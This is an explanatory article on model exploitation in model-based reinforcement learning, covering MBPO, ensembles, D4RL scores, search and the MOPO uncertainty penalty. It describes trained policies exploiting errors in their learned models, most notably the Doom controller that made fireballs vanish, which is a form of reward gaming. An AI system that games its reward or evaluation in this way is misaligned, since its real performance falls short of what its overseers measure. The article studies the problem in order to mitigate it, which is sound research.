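# Overestimated rewards in learned environment models and the penalties used against them

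## How is a policy trained inside a learned model of its environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses the rewards that follow its actions to learn which actions to choose. In the model-based form, the program first uses recorded experience to learn a model that predicts how its environment responds to each action. It then does much of its practice using those predictions instead of acting in the real environment. Some of the predictions are wrong, and training tends to favour behaviour whose rewards the model overestimates, a problem that researchers call model exploitation. The usual defence is to subtract an estimate of the model's uncertainty from each predicted reward.

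Suppose a controller for a house's heater reads the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day every ten minutes, then sets the heater's power. The readings are the *state* s, and the power setting is the *action* a. The *reward* r is a number that scores each step. In this example, it is the negative of the electricity cost, minus a fixed amount for every degree the room is away from 20 °C. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The house and the weather make up the *environment*, which determines the next state and the reward.

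Heating the room at five in the morning costs money at once and brings comfort at seven, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. What the policy should maximise is the expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum is called the *effective horizon* and is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With ten-minute steps, the heater's horizon is 100 minutes for γ = 0.9 and nearly 17 hours for γ = 0.99. At five o'clock, the reward for comfort at seven has 28% of its full weight if γ is 0.9 and 89% if γ is 0.99.

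A program that had to wait for the whole return before learning anything would learn slowly. Most methods therefore fit a *value function* Q(s,a), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and obeying the policy afterwards. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, give the equation that a correct value function satisfies:

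Q(s,a) = E[r + γQ(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over random outcomes. Learning algorithms use this equation to update their estimates. Suppose γ is 0.9, the current estimate for some state and action is −25, the step brings a reward of −1, and the estimate for the next state and action is −20. The target is −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, so the algorithm moves the estimate some way from −25 towards −19. Using one estimate to update another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the algorithm learn without waiting to see all the later rewards, but it also spreads errors. If −20 is too high by 5, the target is too high by 4.5, and the next round of updates carries the error to the states before it.

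Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that recurs throughout this subject, alternates between fitting a value function by bootstrapping and shifting the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. On its own, SAC is model-free, meaning it learns only from real transitions. Model-based methods add an *environment model*, also called a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the term's narrow sense in reinforcement learning as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Other fields use the term more loosely, for almost any learned simulator. For the heater, the model would take the current readings and a power setting, and predict the readings and the reward ten minutes later.

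Policies are trained inside a learned model because real interaction is slow, expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues point out that a half-trained policy cannot experiment on patients or drive in traffic. Physical robots are slow to train and hard to reset after a failure, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). Interaction can also be slow or risky for software agents. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a machine-learning engineering agent, for which a single attempt can mean loading a dataset and training a model. An agent that operates a computer may get its answers instantly, but its mistakes can expose private data or cause irreversible damage.

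### The training loop

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), the template for most of the methods below. MBPO's training loop works as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store every transition: state, action, reward, next state.
2. Fit an ensemble, in this case seven neural networks, to all the stored transitions. Each network predicts the next state and the reward.
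3. Pick a stored state at random. Let the policy choose an action, let the model predict the outcome, and repeat from the predicted state for k steps. The result is an *imagined rollout*.
4. Update the value function and the policy with SAC on the imagined transitions.
5. Go back to the real environment with the improved policy, collect more data and refit the ensemble.

MBPO trains its policy mostly on rollouts generated by an ensemble of learned environment models. For every step in the real environment, it generates 400 of these rollouts and updates the policy 20 to 40 times, which is more than is usually workable in model-free training. It refits the ensemble once every 1,000 real steps.

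The rollouts are short, between 1 and 25 steps depending on the task and the stage of training, although the tasks last 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping makes this possible, because the value estimate at the last imagined state is used in place of all later rewards. Starting from recorded states also helps, because the heater's model can begin one rollout on a January morning and another on an April evening without predicting the months between them.

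Janner and colleagues also tried to derive the right rollout length from theory. They first proved a bound for rollouts that run the full length of the task. If η is a policy's real return and η̂ its return in the model, then

η ≥ η̂ − [2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)]

where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward, ε_m is the model's error on the kind of data it learned from, and ε_π is the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data. (Both are total variation distances: the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.) The first term grows with the square of the effective horizon, which makes the guarantee very weak. With γ = 0.99, rewards no larger than 1, an unchanged policy and a model error of only 0.01, the bound allows a gap of 198, while returns can only lie between −100 and 100.

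A second bound, for k-step rollouts from recorded states, was hardly more encouraging. Taken literally, it implied that the best k was 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the model's training data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more data, and a bound that used the model's error under the new policy did justify short rollouts, provided that error was low enough. Their experiments also supported short rollouts. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged body, rollouts that lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

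The saving in real data was large. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that SAC reached after 3 million. ("Real" needs a qualification here. In these experiments, as in much of the research that followed, a physics simulator called MuJoCo takes the place of reality, and the learned model imitates the simulator.)

Later work has shown that the gain is not general. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO with unchanged settings on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar-looking collection of simulated bodies. On six of them, MBPO failed to improve the policy at all. MBPO without its imagined data is SAC, so the paper attributes the failures to that data. A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), studied the failure with single-step rollouts, where errors cannot accumulate, and found simple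 changes that repaired MBPO on a representative task. Short rollouts therefore limit accumulated error but do not remove other causes of failure.

### Learning with and without new data

MBPO learns *online*, meaning that it keeps collecting data from the real environment. Suppose the heater's model wrongly predicts that full power warms the room in ten minutes at almost no cost. The policy will soon choose full power, and the real room will stay cold while the electricity bill rises. The model will then be refitted on data that includes this experience.

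In *offline* reinforcement learning, this correction never happens. The program has to produce a policy from a fixed dataset, without further contact with the environment. The policy that collected the data is called the *behaviour policy*. For the heater, it might be an old thermostat that never went above 60% power; in a medical dataset, it is the physicians who chose the treatments. The program still fits a model, but only once, and then alternates between imagined rollouts and policy updates, so the mistake about full power remains until someone installs the controller. The program can't avoid this risk by imitating the old thermostat, since a policy has to act differently from the thermostat to improve on it.

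Levine and colleagues use a result about imitation to illustrate the harm of being unable to collect new data. If a policy learns to copy correct actions and errs at a rate ε on states like those in its data, its mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, because one error leads to unfamiliar states where more errors follow. If the policy can instead visit states under its own control and then learn the correct actions for them, its mistakes grow only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes compared with 0.1, plus a constant in both cases. The result is about imitation, but the same mechanism applies to learned environment models, where the learner's own choices also take it away from the data on which it was accurate.

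### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An offline learner cannot test its model in the real environment, so it needs another way to tell where the model is likely to be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. For example, someone in the house occasionally opens a window, and no amount of temperature data will predict when. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Nobody has run this heater at full power, for example, and running it that way for a few hours would resolve the uncertainty about its effect.

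A single network can represent aleatoric uncertainty by outputting a mean and a variance instead of one number. Training raises the variance wherever the recorded outcomes are scattered. Far from the data, however, the variance takes arbitrary values, as Chua and colleagues note, so the network may assign a tiny variance to a prediction about full power that no data supports.

An *ensemble*, which is several models trained separately on the same data, addresses epistemic uncertainty. In the version that Chua and colleagues use, each network gets its own resampled copy of the dataset. Each copy contains N transitions drawn at random with replacement from the N recorded, so some transitions appear more than once and about 37% do not appear. This resampling is called the bootstrap, and it is unrelated to the bootstrapping of value estimates. Where records are plentiful, every copy contains much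 the same information, so the networks agree. With the heater at 40% power, five networks might all predict a room temperature between 18.1 and 18.3 °C. At full power, their predictions might range from 18 to 24 °C because the data do not constrain them there. Five networks were enough in all of Chua and colleagues' experiments.

At each imagined step, MBPO picks one network from its ensemble at random to make the prediction, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the mistakes of any single network. Many offline methods also compute a number u(s,a) from the networks' disagreement, scale it, and subtract it from the predicted reward. However, disagreement is only a sign of error, and networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

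### The D4RL benchmark

Most results on offline learning are reported as scores on D4RL, a collection of datasets and test tasks. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) pair each dataset with the simulator that produced it. A method learns from the dataset alone, and the simulator then measures how good the resulting policy is. They chose simulators because estimating a new policy's return from real-world logs was not reliable enough for a benchmark. The collection includes mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and driving tasks, but the locomotion tasks matter most here. These tasks use three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), with four main kinds of data for each.

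| Dataset | Where the data come from | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | a partly trained SAC policy | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything SAC stored on its way to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data | 2 million |

Returns differ widely in size from one body to another, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

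score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135. A policy that earns 6,000 therefore scores 50.6, and one point equals about 124 units of return. The score uses the undiscounted sum of rewards, even though the methods train on discounted returns.

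On the locomotion tasks, the expert is a SAC agent, and a better policy can score above 100. On the maze task with the four-legged Ant, 100 is instead an estimate of the best possible result. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still describe D4RL as the default offline benchmark, but its original software is no longer maintained, and they have regenerated many of its tasks on current versions. They also published new locomotion datasets with stronger experts. The new HalfCheetah expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, and the new Walker2d expert earns 1.49 times, so a score of 100 is harder to reach on those datasets and their scores are not comparable with D4RL's.

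Small differences in average score between algorithms deserve some suspicion. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the same algorithms can rank in sharply different orders on different groups of tasks, even when each group is about as large as the established benchmarks.

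## Why does training steer a policy towards rewards the model overestimates?

Suppose a policy must choose among ten unfamiliar actions, each with a true reward of 1.0. The model's errors in predicting these rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the model has no general tendency to overestimate. But training favours the action with the highest prediction, and the highest of ten such predictions averages about 1.77. The policy therefore learns to choose an action whose reward the model overestimates by about 0.77 on average.

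This lowers the policy's true reward when a better action is available. Suppose the policy can also choose a familiar action with a true reward of 1.2, and the model predicts that reward accurately because the dataset contains many examples of the action. Any one unfamiliar action has a 34% chance of a prediction above 1.2. With ten of them, the chance that at least one has a higher prediction than the familiar action is about 98.5%. The policy therefore nearly always gives up a reward of 1.2 for a reward of 1.0, while its score in the model goes up. Halving the standard deviation of the errors to 0.25 only reduces the chance of this wrong choice to about 91%.

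More options make the overestimate larger. With a hundred unfamiliar actions, it averages 1.25. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this trade-off. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, V(p) the real return of policy p, and V̂(p) its return in the model. Let p̂ be the policy in Π that scores best in the model, and V* the best real return that any policy can achieve. Then

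V* − V(p̂) ≤ [V* − max V(p)] + 2 max |V(p) − V̂(p)|

where both maxima run over the policies in Π. Adding policies to Π can only shrink the first term, because the set may now contain a better policy. It can only increase the second term, because the set may now contain a policy that the model misjudges more badly.

Arumugam and colleagues also tested the idea on small random environments with ten states and two actions. They limited how thoroughly the planner optimised in the model, either by lowering its discount factor or by making some of its actions random. A moderate limit gave the best returns in the real environment, and the best limit became less strict as the model received more data.

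### How the overestimate grows during training

The ten-action example involves a single choice. Over a long training run, the problem usually gets worse.

One reason is that the policy moves towards states with little data. The model's errors are largest there, so its most inflated predictions tend to be there too. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the usual safeguards against overfitting do not solve this. Testing a model on held-out data shows how well it predicts states like those in the dataset, but training leads the policy to states unlike them.

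Errors also build up along a rollout. If the heater's model predicts a room that is two degrees too warm, the next prediction starts from that temperature, and the policy again chooses among actions whose predictions have their own errors. Suppose the policy faced ten new unfamiliar actions at every step, as in the example, with γ = 0.99. The overestimates of 0.77 per step would add up to 77, on top of a true return of 100.

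Each update makes actions with high imagined returns more likely, including those whose rewards the model overestimates. The next batch of rollouts contains more of these actions, the model overestimates their rewards again, and the next update makes them more likely still. In offline learning, the policy collects no new real experience that could interrupt this cycle.

### Why the errors do not average out

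Random errors in rewards are not always harmful. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, studied their effect on REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that runs the policy K times and estimates how to change it from the results:

ĝ = (1/K) Σ ∇log π(a|s) Ĝ

The sum is over every step of every run. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and Ĝ is the observed return from that step onwards. Actions followed by high returns therefore have the most weight in the update.

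Now add noise to every reward, drawn afresh each time with a mean of zero. An action sometimes gets too much credit and sometimes too little. Timor and colleagues prove that the expected gradient does not change at all. The noise only makes individual estimates more variable, adding at most

σ²HW² / (K(1−γ)²)

to their variance. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, H is the number of steps in a run, and W² is the expected size of the largest squared ∇log π term in a run. Since K is in the denominator, four times as many rollouts cut this bound to a quarter.

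A trained model's errors, by contrast, stay fixed until someone refits the model. In the ten-action example, the errors vary randomly *between* actions, but each action keeps its own error. If the error were drawn anew on each try, a hundred imagined tries of one action would give an average reward within about 0.05 of the true 1.0. With a fixed error, an action that the model scores at 1.77 gets 1.77 on every try.

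Timor and colleagues treat this case by adding a fixed bias b(s,a) to the true reward. The expected gradient then equals the true gradient plus ∇B, where B is the expected discounted sum of b along the policy's trajectories. REINFORCE is now maximising r + b instead of r, and extra rollouts merely estimate the wrong gradient more precisely. The harm comes from differences in b. If the heater's model overstated every reward by the same amount, ∇B would be zero and the policy would learn the same behaviour. (The result assumes that the next states are real, so it covers errors in predicted rewards only.)

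This also helps to explain why MBPO picks a network at random at each imagined step. Different networks make different errors on the same action, so picking among them at random turns part of the fixed error into noise. With five networks whose errors are independent, the average overestimate in the ten-action example would fall from 0.77 to 0.34, but any error that all five share would remain.

### Three sources of inflated return

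An imagined return depends on predicted rewards, predicted states and, in most methods, an estimated value at the end of the rollout. A planner can exploit errors in any of the three, as Evers (2026) notes in *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis on planning with learned models.

The *reward predictor* may be wrong about a situation that the model otherwise predicts well. In the heater example, it might leave out most of the cost of electricity at full power. This is a particular risk when real rewards are rare. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports imagined rewards about 50 times the real ones for an agent in a maze with sparse rewards.

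The predicted next states may be wrong even when the reward formula is exact. If the model predicts a room at 20 °C but the real room would be at 16 °C, the formula gives a high reward for a comfortable temperature that the real room would not have.

The *bootstrapped value* may be too high even when every predicted reward and state is correct. Suppose the next state offers ten actions of equal true value, and the value estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate is about 0.77 too high on average, so with γ = 0.9 the target is 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69 too high. If every state is like this, the error accumulates over repeated updates until the values are about 6.9 too high. The edge-of-reach problem is a severe variant in which short rollouts end in states whose values no update corrects.

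For rewards and next states, Timor and colleagues derive a bound that keeps the two errors apart:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))]

J is the policy's real return and Ĵ is its return in the model. ε_rew and ε_dyn are the model's largest errors in predicting the reward and the next state. The constants L_r, L_f and L_π limit how fast the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change as their inputs change. The bound applies only to deterministic environments where γL_f(1+L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and the other two constants equal to 1, the bound is 10ε_rew + 180ε_dyn. An error in the next state can affect the return much more than a reward error of the same size because it alters every later state and reward.

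The bound is loose, so these coefficients don't indicate typical sizes. It held in all 525 of Timor and colleagues' numerical tests, but the median gap in return was only 1.5% of the bound. In an artificial control task, they also found that ten times as much data cut the squared error of the reward predictor by a factor of about nine, but that of the next-state predictor by a factor of only 1.3. The difference may arise because a reward is a single number and a state consists of many, though the exact factors depend on the task and the networks.

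### Early demonstrations

The best-known early case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018; not the 2026 paper of the same name), which used a task based on the video game *Doom*. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a model on them to predict a compressed version of the next video frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the model. The controller earned the same reward for every step it survived, and the algorithm used only the total score, so there was no reward predictor or value function to exploit. Any overestimate of the score had to come from the predicted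 states, including the predicted deaths.

In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the model's monsters from firing during some rollouts. In others, it moved so that fireballs vanished as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the controller found them easily because its inputs included the model's internal state, which amounts to seeing the game engine's memory.

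To remedy this, they made the model more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model samples from its predictions, and they trained controllers at five temperatures. The scores below are averages with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
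| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the end in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. At 1.15, it survived longer in the game than in the model, because the model had become harder than the game. Raising the temperature made the model more random and its errors harder to exploit, but at 1.30 the task became so hard that the controller learned less.

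The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the lowest-temperature result, because the controller had to find the movements that made the fireballs vanish. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100, so training did not need to search for an error.

Kurutach and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simulated robots the same year. Their method, ME-TRPO, uses the same kind of training loop as MBPO. They gave the algorithm the true reward function, so here too the errors came from predicted states. When they used a single network as the model for Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

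ME-TRPO replaces the single network with an ensemble and, like MBPO, picks members at random. After every five updates, it checks the policy against all the members, and it stops the round soon after fewer than 70% of them predict an improvement. Kurutach and colleagues compared one network with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20. Performance kept improving as they added networks, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Ant, whose movements are harder to model. Across six tasks, the full method matched model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the real data.

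Two of their further comparisons show how the ensemble helped. Averaging the networks' predictions still let the policy overfit on HalfCheetah, where picking a network at random worked better. Stopping each round according to the policy's *real* return, which an actual application could not measure so freely, also gave worse results than the ensemble's check. They explain that this rule was too cautious. It made the policy explore less and gave the model poorer data, so some failed attempts are useful to an online learner.

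The name of the problem has changed over time. Kurutach and colleagues call it *model bias* and trace it to papers from 1997 and 2011. That name can mislead, since the problem arises in the ten-action example without any bias. Arumugam and colleagues prefer *planner overfitting*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites Ha and Schmidhuber and the MBPO paper for the term *model exploitation*. It formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the order opposite to their true order. The *Doom* case remains a standard illustration, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

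### Search with an accurate model

Some agents use their model while acting as well as for training. In *model predictive control*, the agent tries many action sequences in the model before each real step. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards over a few steps plus a value estimate for the last state. It then takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again. Choosing the highest-scoring sequence is the same kind of selection as in the ten-action example.

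*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) tests the expectation that such a search helps when the model is accurate. It uses two similar algorithms, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 normally searches three steps ahead. MR.Q normally acts without search and learns to predict next states only to get a useful representation of the current one. Chang and colleagues gave both algorithms the same search procedure and compared each with its own search-free version.

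Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks but made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17, even though the two models were about equally accurate. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, MR.Q lost 757 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to the value function. With search on, the recorded data contain the actions the search selected, but the value function's update uses the action the *policy network* would take in the next state. The data may contain little information about that action, so its value is partly a guess, and the policy network is trained towards actions whose guessed values are high. The researchers compared estimated values with real returns and found that adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. Search helped only on Ant, which also had the least overestimation.

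Changing the value estimates directly gave stronger evidence than the pattern across 17 tasks, which could have other causes. Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest of their estimates, both in the updates and in the search. If ten unbiased estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest is on average 0.77 too low, so using it counteracts the selection of high scores. On a group of five locomotion tasks, MR.Q had a normalised score of 1.46 without search and 0.67 with it. The new version, which also included a few smaller changes, scored 1.54 with search. Reducing the ten value functions to two lowered its score by 0.63. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the new version scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.84 of MR.Q without search.

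These results show that an accurate environment model is not enough. They also suggest a limit to penalties based on the model's uncertainty, because such a penalty may be small where the value function is too high. The results concern bootstrapped values, so errors in rewards or next states could still be harmful.

Search can also fail without any overestimation. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads onwards at each step and the other nine lead to a dead end. Even with a perfect model and perfect values, a search that tries 1,000 random sequences finds the right path 63% of the time when the path has three steps, and about once in ten million searches when it has ten. A better model would not help, although following the perfect value function would.

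Spieler and Behnke (2026), however, report more encouraging results with *Dream-MPC*, which starts from five action sequences proposed by a learned policy, improves each with one gradient step in the model, and replans after every real action. They tested it on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-link arm upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the gap between predicted and real returns was small, even though this version looked 15 steps ahead and had no uncertainty penalty. Spieler and Behnke think the planning horizon was short enough to limit errors and that replanning may have corrected some of them.

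Those two features cannot be the whole explanation, because MR.Q's search looked only three steps ahead and also replanned at every step, yet it produced inflated values. The number of candidates may matter too, because the highest of five noisy scores is usually less inflated than the highest of the 512 that TD-MPC2 compares in each round of its search. Acrobot Swingup is also a small problem, with a single action dimension. On Dog Run, which has 38, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

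## How does subtracting uncertainty from the predicted reward work?

In the example with ten unfamiliar actions, the policy chose badly because it compared inflated predictions with an accurate one. Suppose the learner subtracts from each predicted reward at least the size of that prediction's error. An unfamiliar action with a true reward of 1.0 then scores at most 1.0, and the familiar action, worth 1.2, is chosen as long as its deduction is below 0.2. The learner does not know the errors, so it has to subtract an upper estimate of them.

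That covers errors in the reward. It is less obvious how much reward to deduct when the heater's model predicts a room that is four degrees too warm. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out an answer and built an algorithm on it, model-based offline policy optimization. The algorithm is essentially MBPO with a fixed dataset and the reward r − λu(s,a) in place of r. (MOReL, which appeared at the same time, ends a rollout when the uncertainty is too high.)

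### From wrong next states to a wrong return

The derivation first assumes that the reward function is known, so that the model can only be wrong about next states. Let T(s,a) be the real distribution of the next state and T̂(s,a) the model's. Let V(s) be the *real* return that policy π would earn from state s onwards. The model's error at a state and action, measured in units of return, is then

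G(s,a) = E[V(s′)] with s′ from T̂(s,a) − E[V(s′)] with s′ from T(s,a)

Suppose the heater's model predicts 20 °C after ten minutes at full power, but the real room reaches only 16 °C. If the policy would earn −10 starting from 20 °C and −30 starting from 16 °C, G is −10 − (−30) = 20. A temperature error that has no effect on later rewards gives G = 0, however large it is.

Yu and colleagues start from a result known as the telescoping lemma, which they adapted from earlier work:

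η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Σ γᵗ E[G(sₜ,aₜ)]

As before, η̂ is the policy's return in the model and η is its real return. The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of the policy's path *in the model*. With γ = 0.9, the heater's error adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the overestimate if it happens at the first step, and 6.3 if it happens ten steps later.

The proof uses a series of hybrid runs. Let W_j be the expected return when the policy takes its first j steps in the model and all later steps in the real environment. W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the modelled return as j grows. The runs for W_j and W_{j+1} share the same first j steps, then reach the same state and choose the same action there. They differ only in whether the real environment or the model supplies the next state. After that, both continue in the real environment, where V gives the return. The difference between W_j and W_{j+1}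 is therefore γ^{j+1} times the expected G at that step. Adding up these differences over all j cancels the intermediate hybrids and leaves the difference between the modelled and real returns.

The lemma is exact, and it involves the path that the learner can generate for itself. Moving G to the other side gives the real return as the discounted sum of r − γG along the modelled path. Since G is never larger than its absolute value, it follows that

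η(π) ≥ Σ γᵗ E[r(sₜ,aₜ) − γ|G(sₜ,aₜ)|]

This step already costs something. The absolute value also penalises errors that make the model too pessimistic, which no policy could exploit.

### From an unknown error to a penalty

The learner cannot compute G, because G depends on the real value function V. Yu and colleagues instead bound |G| using the distance between the distributions T̂ and T. They define this distance as the largest difference in expected value between the two distributions for any function in some broad class. If V belongs to that class, up to a scale factor c, then |G| is at most c times this distance. The distance depends on which class is chosen.

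One option assumes only that rewards are bounded. If they lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1−γ), and

|G(s,a)| ≤ r_max/(1−γ) × D_TV(T̂(s,a), T(s,a))

D_TV is again the total variation distance. If the model puts the chance of an open window at 5% and the real chance is 8%, with everything else correct, the distance is 0.03. (Yu and colleagues give the same constant for rewards between −r_max and r_max. That case needs twice the constant when total variation is a gap in probability, because V then spans twice the range.)

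The other option is to assume that V changes by at most L_v per unit of distance between states. The bound is then L_v times the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If the model and the environment are deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and the real next state. In the heater example, a value that falls by 20 over four degrees suggests an L_v of 5 per degree, so the bound is 5 × 4 = 20, which equals G. For a prediction that missed by a tenth of a degree, the bound would be only 0.5.

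Yu and colleagues prefer total variation unless something is known about the task, because in their setting it is generally impossible to check whether V really changes that slowly. The last step is to assume an *admissible* error estimator, a function u(s,a) that is at least as large as the chosen distance at every state and action. Setting λ = γc gives

η(π) ≥ Σ γᵗ E[r(sₜ,aₜ) − λu(sₜ,aₜ)] = η̃(π)

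The return under the penalised reward, η̃, is therefore a lower bound on the real return. The bound holds for every policy, including one that training has selected for its high score in the model, so exploiting the model's errors cannot raise a policy's penalised return above its real return.

### What the theorem guarantees

A low enough bound is easy to produce, so Yu and colleagues also prove that maximising this one finds a good policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along the path of policy π in the model. Then

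η(π̂) ≥ max over all π of [η(π) − 2λε_u(π)]

The proof compares π̂ with any other policy π. The real return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least that of π because π̂ has the highest penalised return. The penalised return of π is its return in the model minus λε_u(π). The model may also underestimate the real return of π by up to another λε_u(π), which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

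Suppose the behaviour policy has a real return of 60 and its accumulated penalty λε_u is 2. A moderately different policy would earn 80 with a penalty of 5, and a very different one would earn 95 with a penalty of 20. Subtracting twice the penalty from each return, as the theorem does, gives 56, 70 and 55, so the learned policy earns at least 70.

Yu and colleagues argue informally that the model should be fairly accurate along the behaviour policy's path, so ε_u should be small there and the learned policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. The theorem still allows it to do worse than the behaviour policy by up to 2λε_u.

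The penalty on a policy that leaves the data depends on how wrong the model might be, not on how unusual the behaviour is. If the heater's model has learned the physics well enough to predict 70% power correctly from data that stop at 60%, and u is small there, the policy can use 70% power with little penalty. A method that only kept the policy close to the old thermostat would rule this out. If the model is perfect and u = 0 everywhere, the theorem implies that the method finds the best possible policy. When the model is imperfect, maximising the penalised reward balances the possible gain against the risk, so nobody has to decide in advance how far the policy may stray from the data.

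### Extending the argument to a learned reward

In most applications, the model predicts the reward as well. If r̂ is the predicted reward, the gap between modelled and real return gains a second part:

η̂(π) − η(π) = Σ γᵗ E[r̂(sₜ,aₜ) − r(sₜ,aₜ) + γG(sₜ,aₜ)]

A safe penalty now has to cover both |r̂ − r| and γ|G|. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as an extra component of the next state, so that u bounds the error on the pair (s′, r). The model may then get the expectation of r + γV(s′) wrong. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, this quantity lies between 0 and r_max/(1−γ), so the total variation version needs λ = r_max/(1−γ) instead of γr_max/(1−γ). Learning the reward therefore raises λ only from 99 to 100 when γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1.

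The derivation does not cover the rule for when an episode ends. In Hopper, for example, an episode ends when the robot falls, and a model that missed falls would overestimate the return. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) note in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that MOPO and similar methods copy this rule from the real environment, and they consider this an unrealistic advantage.

### The size of the theoretical penalty

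With known rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99 in the theory. A total variation error of 0.01 then reduces the predicted reward by 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward of 1. If the model had this error everywhere, ε_u would be 1 for every policy and the theorem's bound on the loss would be 198, although returns can only lie between 0 and 100. MBPO's bound gave the same figure for this error. For the bound to be 10, the error would have to average about 0.0005.

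The MuJoCo tasks are harder still because their physics is deterministic. The real next state is a single point, and a model that spreads its prediction over a bell curve gives that exact point a probability of zero. The total variation distance is therefore 1 at every state, however good the model is, so the penalty is 99 everywhere and does not steer the policy toward some states over others. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem, but it requires the constant L_v, which nobody knows. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) uses the Wasserstein distance to justify comparing uncertainty estimates with the plain prediction error in these tasks.

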